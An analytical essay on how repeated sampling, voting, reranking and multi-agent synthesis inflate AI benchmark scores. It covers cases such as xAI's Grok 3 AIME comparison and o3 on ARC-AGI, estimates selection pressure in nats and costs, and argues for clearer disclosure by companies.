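Voting corrects only mistakes that vary between answers, so the small gain on GPQA suggests that o1 mostly repeated its remaining errors. With a single answer, o1 scored four points higher than o1-preview, but with voting o1-preview came out slightly ahead, by a margin small enough to be chance.

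### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that its reasoning model had scored 93.3% on that year's AIME, and noted in brackets that this was at cons@64. The dispute was about comparing the figure with an OpenAI model's score for a single attempt. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the numbers on both sides:

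| Model | One answer | Vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini (high effort) | 86.6% | – |

The OpenAI model beats both xAI models when each gives one answer, but it comes last if its single-answer score is compared with their consensus scores. xAI's smaller model also scores higher than its larger one with a single answer but lower with consensus.

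An OpenAI employee publicly objected to the comparison. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that xAI had followed OpenAI's own practice. Data Phoenix disagrees, because OpenAI had compared o3-mini's score from single answers with the older o1's score from voting over 64 answers. That comparison put the new model at a disadvantage, and it still won, whereas xAI's comparison favoured its own new models.

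That seems a fair distinction, and both companies had disclosed which method they used. But in the text of its announcement, xAI follows the AIME result with 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on a programming benchmark without saying whether these also came from a vote. It tells users to press a Think button to get the model's reasoning, but does not say that the button draws 64 answers.

### Why voting levels off

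Adding answers to a vote stops helping once the outcome has settled. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew 10,000 answers to each problem from Meta's Llama 3 models and measured coverage, which here means pass@k. They then tried to find the correct answers by majority vote, by the highest score from a reward model, and by a vote weighted by those scores.

The 8-billion-parameter model produced at least one correct answer for 79.8% of MATH problems when it generated 100 answers to each, and for 95.3% when it generated 10,000. With the same increase, the accuracy of selection methods such as voting and reward models rose only from 38.7% to 39.8%. These methods therefore missed more than half of the problems that the model had solved at least once.

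Coverage often followed a simple curve:

coverage ≈ exp(a · k^(−b))

Here a is negative and b is positive, so coverage approaches 100% as k grows. Fitting the curve to the two MATH figures gives b ≈ 0.34, which would put coverage at roughly 90% with 1,000 answers. Brown and colleagues caution that such curves are less exact than the scaling laws for training, and some of their results did not closely follow such a curve.

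Voting cannot match this curve because, on some problems, 1% or fewer of the model's answers were correct. Drawing more samples on those problems makes it nearly certain that a correct answer will appear but also that it will lose the vote.

The reward model had no such built-in limit, since a correct answer needed only one high score to be chosen. It was among the best open models for judging reasoning, yet its benefit also levelled off at about 100 answers. Choosing from 10,000 answers applies up to 8.2 nats of selection pressure. Brown and colleagues describe a plateau over this range rather than the fall in quality seen with Cobbe's verifier, so more selection can stop improving results without visibly making them worse.

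The model might have reached its rare correct answers by luck, in which case a scorer would have no valid reasoning to recognise. To test this, the team read 105 chains of reasoning that led to correct answers on GSM8K, the easier school maths set. More than 90% were valid, even on problems the model seldom solved. Luck probably matters more for weaker models. The small model Pythia-160M went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Many MATH answers are short numbers that a model could guess.

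### Self-verification

Zhao and colleagues found that a model could pick out more of its rare correct answers by checking its own solutions. Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each candidate solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, searched it for errors, and judged it correct or incorrect. It repeated this many times for each candidate and averaged the verdicts. If the leading candidates scored within 5% of one another but disagreed on the answer, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair.

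| Problems solved | AIME 2024 (of 15) | MATH (of 500) | LiveBench Math (of 200) | LiveBench Reasoning (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote of 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote of 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| Self-verification of 200 | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences between the two votes mean little. Self-verification had a clear advantage on LiveBench Reasoning, where it solved 22 more problems than the vote of 200. On MATH, its advantage depended on the paired comparisons. Without them, it solved 457 problems, three fewer than the vote.

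The sample count leaves out most of the computation. In their scaling experiments, Zhao and colleagues generated 50 verdicts for each of 200 solutions, or 10,000 extra requests per problem. But using the same computation for a larger vote would not have closed the accuracy gap, because on the AIME a vote over 10,000 solutions was no more accurate than a vote over 50.

Zhao and colleagues tested how pool size affects the verifier, using only questions that voting got wrong and for which the pool contained at least one correct answer. Accuracy on these questions rose with the number of candidates. They attribute this to the quality of the reasoning, because a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is also rigorous and easy to check. A larger pool also contains more wrong solutions that could fool the verifier, which is the winner's curse, but up to 200 candidates, or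 4.3 nats, the improvement in correct solutions evidently had the larger effect.

### 250 attempts at a bug report

SWE-bench Lite tests whether a model can fix real bugs reported on GitHub. Brown and colleagues ran a coding agent based on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 times on each bug. It fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt, and for 56% of them, at least one of the 250 attempts succeeded. The best single-attempt system at the time, which used stronger models, fixed 43%.

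The benchmark's tests identified the successful attempts, so the 56% is a pass@250 score. A programmer with a new bug report often has no test for that bug, and would have to find the working fix among 250 proposed changes. The project's existing tests could rule out changes that break something else, but they may not show whether the bug is gone.

The cost comparison has the same limitation. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for $10.80 in total. One attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51, and one with GPT-4o fixed 24% for $39. For a team with good tests, the DeepSeek model is a bargain. A team without them would also have to pay someone to review five changes per bug, which would almost certainly cost more than the team saved on tokens.

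Unreliable tests can also inflate scores from repeated attempts. The team found that 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different results for the same code. With 250 attempts, faulty fixes have many chances to pass by luck. The results were similar without these problems, so luck does not explain the large gain.

### Reported systems and sold systems

Some of the most widely reported scores came from systems that customers could not use. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports a GPQA score of 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, using compute equivalent to 256 samples, a learned scoring model to select the answer, and up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning. Best-of-256 applies up to 4.55 nats of selection pressure. Anthropic said this kind of parallel computation was not available in the deployed model. The post's charts plot accuracy against the number of samples,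 but its text gives no single-answer score alongside the 84.8%.

The charts also include a pass@N line, which rises above both the vote and the scoring model. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025), a newsletter article, stresses that this line is not an evaluation result, because it only records whether any of the N answers was correct. Each question has four options, so guessing alone would produce part of the rise.

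The gap was larger for OpenAI's o3. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported results for a preview version on 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Four months later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported results for the released version.

| Version | Samples per puzzle | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview | 6 | 75.7% | $26 |
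| o3-preview | 1,024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| Released o3, medium effort | Not stated | 53% | Not stated |
| Released o3, low effort | Not stated | 41% | Not stated |

Both preview runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so they differed in the number of samples, not in how long the model reasoned in each. Increasing the number of samples from 6 to 1,024 eliminated about half of the failures. ARC Prize did not publish a single-sample score for the preview or say how the system turned its samples into an answer. If the system returned one of its samples unaltered, the ceiling on selection pressure rose from 1.0 to 5.9 nats.

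OpenAI told ARC Prize that the released o3 did not offer the preview's level of computation. Less computation is one possible reason for the lower scores, but the released o3 was also a different model, which OpenAI had adapted for chat and other products. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles and did not train the released version on them directly. At high effort, the released model answered 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize left this result out of its ranking because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be easier.

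The dollar figures are less stable than the sample counts. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original cost of the six-sample run on 400 public puzzles as $6,677. ARC Prize's table now lists $66,772, because the organisation recalculated its costs when OpenAI published prices for comparable models. That figure also looks out of date, since the run's 111 million tokens would cost about $8,900 at the $80 per million that ARC Prize adopted in December 2025. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, much less than the 1,024-sample run cost per puzzle at either price.

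A score can also differ between the announcement and the product even when the number of samples is the same. When Zhao and colleagues ran o1-preview through OpenAI's API, it scored 26% on the AIME, below the 44% OpenAI had published. On LiveBench Reasoning, it scored 77%, above the published 67%. The AIME gap is fewer than three problems, so chance may account for much of it.

### Effort, agents and harnesses in 2026

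Some recent results list the reasoning effort or number of agents instead of a sample count. OpenAI's results table for GPT-5.6, for example, separates the ordinary model from the four-agent ultra setting. These labels help customers find the matching product, but "max effort" alone does not show whether a score comes from one run, an average of several, or a choice among them.

Labels can also be hard to compare across companies. The blogger onyxdigital points out in *The table was honest* that one published comparison tested xAI's Grok 4.6 at high effort and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at max. According to the same post, xAI publishes less detail about its trials than Anthropic normally does. This is one blogger's reading of a few releases, so it doesn't show how common single-attempt headline scores are across the industry.

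A full account of samples and agents would still omit the harness, the software that passes information between a model and its task. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives two headline scores for OpenAI's flagship model, 62.7% and 99.9%, and describes no voting or reranking for either. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules and goals the player has to work out. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

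| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At max effort, Astra scored 36 percentage points higher with the Adapter than with the Standard harness, a gain four times what a vote over 64 samples added to o1's AIME score. Astra even did better with the Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at max effort. The max-effort run cost about $17,300 with the Adapter and $26,100 with the Standard harness. A model that loses its earlier reasoning presumably has to work out the same rules again.

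The two headline scores involve a little selection, since each is the best of six effort settings. With the Adapter, this selection adds 1.3 points over using max effort throughout.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the fair comparison between companies, because every model gets the same interface. The Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the memory features its own company built for it. For a developer who can use those features, the Adapter score of 99.9% may be the better guide to performance on this kind of task.

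## Whether deployed selection is getting stronger

Products whose workings companies have described used about as many candidates or agents per answer in 2026 as in 2022, usually a handful and at most 16. Contest and benchmark runs peaked at a million samples but used far fewer by 2025. These counts aren't enough to tell whether deployed selection is getting stronger, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its Pro settings work, and because selection can also build up over the steps of a long task or through training.

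### Selection from 2020 to 2026

The table below includes o1 pro mode, which OpenAI launched in December 2024 at $200 a month without disclosing its algorithm (*Higher Reasoning*). It also includes a beta API feature, described in OpenAI's *Multi-agent* guide, in which a root agent starts subagents and combines their work. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) tested five models on 68 open conjectures, a set also called FrontierMath Erdős.

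The last column gives the best-of-n ceiling. "Not defined" means the formulas don't apply, because a model wrote a new answer or the search ran over many rounds.

| Date | System | Setting | Candidates or agents | Selector | Nats, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | Chai | Sold | 4 | Reward model | 0.64 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 pro mode | Sold | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| June 2025 | Codex | Sold | 1 to 4 | The user | 0.64 |
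| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | Sold | Several | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 pro | Sold | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown |
| 2025 | Cursor 2.0 | Sold | Up to 8 | The user | 1.2 |
| 2026 | Grok 4.20 multi-agent | Sold (beta) | 4 or 16 | Leader agent synthesises | Not defined |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 ultra | Sold | 4 by default | Primary agent synthesises | Not defined |
| July 2026 | OpenAI API multi-agent | Sold (beta) | 3 subagents at once by default | Root agent synthesises | Not defined |
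| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Sold | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2025 | AlphaEvolve | Production | Thousands per search | Scoring program | Not defined |
| 2020 | Meena | Demonstration | 20 | Model's own probability | 2.0 |
| 2021 | WebGPT | Demonstration | 64 | Reward model | 3.2 |
| 2022 | LaMDA | Demonstration | 16 | Probability and length | 1.8 |
| 2022 | AlphaCode | Demonstration | 1,000,000 | Tests and clusters | 12.8 |
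| 2023 | AlphaCode 2 | Demonstration | 1,000,000 | Tests, clusters, learned score | 12.8 |
| 2024 | AlphaProof at the olympiad | Demonstration | Two to three days of search and training | Lean | Not defined |
| 2024 | o1 on the AIME | Demonstration | 1,000 | Learned score | 5.9 |
| 2024 | o1-ioi | Demonstration | 10,000 per subtask | Tests, clusters, learned score | 8.2 |
| Dec 2024 | o3-preview on ARC-AGI-1 | Demonstration | 1,024 | Undisclosed | 5.9 |
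| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA | Demonstration | 256 | Learned score | 4.5 |
| Feb 2025 | o3 on Codeforces | Demonstration | 1,162 | Learned score | 6.1 |
| Oct 2025 | GenCluster | Demonstration | 5,000 per subtask | Tournament judged by a model | 7.5 |
| Sept 2026 | FrontierMath Erdős | Demonstration | One agent run, up to $300 or 72 hours | Lean | Not defined |

Among sold products that return a candidate unaltered, the ceiling on selection pressure has risen only from 0.64 nats in Chai to 1.2 in Cursor, where a person makes the choice. The newer multi-agent products combine the outputs of several agents instead. OpenAI's API defaults to three active subagents, which OpenAI recommends for most workloads, but it sets no fixed upper limit on active or total subagents. OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* also uses three in its example, while Daniel Vaughan's *The Responses API Multi-Agent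 Beta* (2026) shows a Codex configuration with six agent threads.

These settings cap the number of agents, and the actual number may be lower. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra may delegate to subagents less often than they would like.

There is too little evidence from production systems to establish a trend. AlphaEvolve draws fewer language-model samples than FunSearch did but may test far more candidates, so even the direction of change is unclear.

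In demonstrations, the ceiling on selection pressure fell from 12.8 nats in 2022 and 2023 to between 4.5 and 8.2 in 2024 and 2025. Some recent benchmark scores measure consistency rather than the best of several attempts. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, answered 62.5% of questions in one financial analysis test correctly on all five independent attempts. A best-of-5 score would hide inconsistency between attempts.

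### What an extra nat costs

Best-of-n soon becomes expensive because its cost grows in proportion to n, while the selection pressure grows only with the logarithm of n. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists Astra's output at $40 per million tokens. At that price, a candidate of 20,000 tokens (an invented figure) costs 80 cents, excluding input.

| Candidates | Cost per answer | Nats, at most | Cost of each nat added since the row above |
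|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.80 | 0 | – |
| 4 | $3.20 | 0.64 | $4 |
| 16 | $12.80 | 1.84 | $8 |
| 64 | $51.20 | 3.17 | $29 |
| 256 | $205 | 4.55 | $112 |
| 1,024 | $819 | 5.93 | $444 |

Going from 16 candidates to 1,024 takes 64 times as much compute and adds about 4.1 nats of selection pressure. The gain in quality grows more slowly still. If quality follows a bell curve, the gain from 1,024 candidates is only about 1.8 times the gain from 16, even with a perfect scorer.

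Falling prices work in the other direction. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. It multiplies the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest market price at the time. The estimates are rough, with 90% confidence intervals of 2.4 to 11.5 for GPQA and 5.3 to 25.9 for competition maths.

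Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) finds a similar range and gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on a hard maths benchmark. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the cost of reaching that score fell about threefold over eight months.

A company that kept its price per answer constant and spent all of these savings on more candidates could go from 16 candidates to 1,024 in about two to two and a half years. None of the products in the table shows growth close to this. Codex offered up to four versions in June 2025, and ultra used four agents by default in July 2026. At the estimated rate of price decline, the money that bought four would have bought 20 to 40 a year later.

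### Where the money went instead

Developers seem to have spent much of the savings from falling prices on larger models and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, even as the price of reaching any given score fell. They counted the cost of one pass through each benchmark, even where the testers ran 8 to 16 passes, so the increase doesn't come from repeated testing. The estimate rests on only a handful of record-setting models per benchmark.

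In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Toby Ord calculates the hourly cost of agents that write software by dividing the cost of a task by the time a skilled person would need for it. From a METR chart, he estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, about what a human engineer costs. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs are rising exponentially as agents take on longer tasks. He warns that the chart covers few models and that its prices for OpenAI's reasoning models may be too high.

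Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects that a bigger job naturally uses more computation. It defines inference scaling as occurring only when better performance comes from spending a larger fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. A new model that does more at the same fraction has improved in some other way. Epoch AI replies to Ord that high costs are temporary. If the first AI to complete some task costs $50,000, completing that task would cost $500 two years later at the fastest rate of decline.

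This debate is mostly about longer runs. Epoch AI notes that Ord's estimates largely leave out other ways of spending more, such as best-of-n. Rising spending per task is therefore poor evidence of rising selection pressure. Longer runs may even limit selection, because if each attempt costs ten times as much, the same budget pays for a tenth as many attempts.

### Current budgets for proof search

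Epoch AI's runs on FrontierMath Erdős show what a demonstration whose checker is sound costs in late 2026. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose the benchmark's 68 conjectures as the most interesting and difficult ones still open. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture and could revise its proof until the proof passed Lean's checks, or until the model had spent $300 or worked for 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two conjectures, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none.

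Astra had a larger budget than intended because OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the software used GPT-5.6 Sol's rates. Attempts that reached the $300 limit actually cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at the true prices. They put the cost of the benchmark run at roughly $20,000, which matches 68 attempts at $300, but at the true prices Astra's 65 unsuccessful attempts alone cost about $36,000.

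The team then made more attempts with larger budgets and different agent setups, which Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports separately from the benchmark scores. Astra solved five conjectures in total. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. Another 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced no solutions.

The filter formula gives a rough figure for how much selection these repeated attempts involved:

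| Conjecture | Solved in | Cost of each solution | Selection among whole attempts (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 attempts | $47 to $271 | About 0 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 attempts | $154 to $249 | About 0 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 attempts | $405 and $1,384 | 0.7 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 attempts | $363 | 1.1 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 attempts | $617 | 1.1 |

With so few attempts, the true success rates could be quite different from the measured ones. The last column also leaves out the drafts that Astra rejected or repaired within an attempt, which may represent far more selection. Still, repeating whole attempts added little selection pressure for the money spent, because most of that money probably went to conjectures that Astra never solved.

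These budgets are far larger than what chat products spend on a reply. The $300 limit for one conjecture would pay for 15 months of ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month.

### The case that selection stays weak

Selection may stay weak because extra candidates cost too much for what they add. Chai stopped at four because of cost and delay, and the products that disclose a number today are still close to four. This explanation fits the table well, but numbers are mostly missing for the most expensive settings, which are the most likely to use more candidates.

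Products may also be moving away from maximisation altogether. OpenAI recommends its multi-agent feature for tasks that divide into independent parts. In its main example, one agent checks a code change for mistakes, another for security problems and a third for missing tests. Their findings complement one another, so the root agent doesn't have to choose between them. The multi-agent products in the table all use synthesis, which supports this argument. But OpenAI also suggests the feature for comparing proposals and exploring separate approaches, where the root agent may keep one agent's answer and discard the rest.

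Training can also teach a model to do checks that were previously done outside it, as OpenAI argues happened with o3. The fall in the number of samples used in contests is consistent with this, although stronger models would need fewer samples anyway. This shift also moves some of the selection pressure from inference to training.

### The case that selection is getting stronger

In *Agents Running in Parallel Get There Faster*, Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Baidu, expects the number of agents that can usefully work in parallel to be "very high". He argues that cheaper tokens make it worthwhile to use many more tokens, and that running agents in parallel avoids a long wait. In most of his examples, the agents divide up work, such as reading several web pages at once. He also mentions systems that generate many alternative programs, or that use one model to combine several models' answers.

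The table only partly supports Ng's forecast. The largest disclosed number of agents in a sold product has risen from 4 to 16, and OpenAI's API has no fixed cap, but the defaults remain at three or four. Larger teams also cost more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) finds that multi-agent orchestration multiplied the cost of data-analysis tasks by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

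Sampling from cheap models could increase selection much faster. In the same tests, a task cost $8.46 with a single GPT-6 Astra agent and $0.055 with a GLM agent. One Astra run therefore costs as much as about 154 GLM runs, and choosing the best of 154 would apply up to 4.0 nats of selection. This makes sense only if the selector can identify the good runs. None of the products in the table is known to work this way.

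Newer models also make repeated attempts cheaper. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. A customer could run the new model three times for the price of one run of the old one, but best-of-3 adds at most 0.43 nats.

A stronger argument is that an agent on a long task can select at every step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, writes two versions of each and keeps the one with the higher score. Each choice applies at most 0.19 nats, but together they can reach 9.7, as much as picking the best of about 43,000 complete runs. The agent writes only twice as much as in a single run. Selection of this kind grows in proportion to the length of the task, so it avoids the steep increase in samples that best-of-n needs for each extra nat.

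Chai already selects at every message, but OpenAI and xAI do not mention scoring each step in their descriptions of ultra and Grok 4.20. Selecting at each step would require a scorer that can judge half-finished work, which is often harder than judging the result. As agents take on longer tasks, though, a developer with such a scorer would need much less compute to select at each step than to run the whole task thousands of times.

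Developers can also feed selected answers back into training. Epoch AI describes how a smaller model can learn from the reasoning of a stronger one, and Meta trained Llama 2 on answers chosen by best-of-n. If a developer picks the best of 16 answers to each training question, and training makes the model's ordinary answers exactly as good by the same score, then picking the best of 16 answers from the new model would be equivalent to best-of-256 from the original. After a third round of selection and training, one ordinary answer would be equivalent to best-of-4,096 from the original.

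The final model is 7.3 nats from the original, although the developer drew only 48 answers per question and customers draw one. Real training wouldn't reproduce the selected answers so exactly. Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of more inference depend crucially on whether companies use it for customers or inside training. The table counts only candidates drawn when someone uses the model, so it would leave out selection during training.

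### What companies would need to disclose

The most useful missing facts are how many parallel runs the Pro settings use and how they select among them. OpenAI's *o3-pro* describes the model as a version of o3 "with more compute", and OpenAI's *GPT-5 pro* uses similar wording. Price is only a weak clue. According to TechRepublic's *Have Some Spare Cash?*, o1-pro cost ten times as much per token as o1. Selecting one of ten independent runs would explain that price, but so would longer reasoning or a higher profit margin. Selecting one of ten runs would apply at most 1.4 nats.

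Developers can now get a better clue from the API, where GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models have a pro mode that does more work for each answer. OpenAI bills all of that work at the model's standard token rates, so running the same prompts with and without pro mode, at the same reasoning effort, would show how many times more tokens pro mode uses. If it used five times as many, a hundred full-length runs per answer would be very unlikely, but developers couldn't tell whether the model had done five runs or one very long one.

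Historical prices are little help in judging whether deployed selection is getting stronger. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates the price per task from a model's list price and the output tokens the model needs for a fixed set of tests. For 66% of its observations, it applies token counts from July or August 2026 to earlier months, so those estimates wouldn't reflect any increase in a product's runs per answer during that time.

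For multi-agent products, the number of agents that actually start would be more informative than the default number. It would also help to know how often the final answer just repeats one agent's work, because the best-of-n ceiling would apply in those cases.

Announced research results also tend to lack a count of failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. Without the number of failed attempts, outsiders can't tell whether a proof came easily or was the one success in thousands of attempts.

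Companies would also need to disclose how they chose the answers they trained on, because a product that draws one answer per question could reflect more selection, through its training, than one that openly runs 16 agents.
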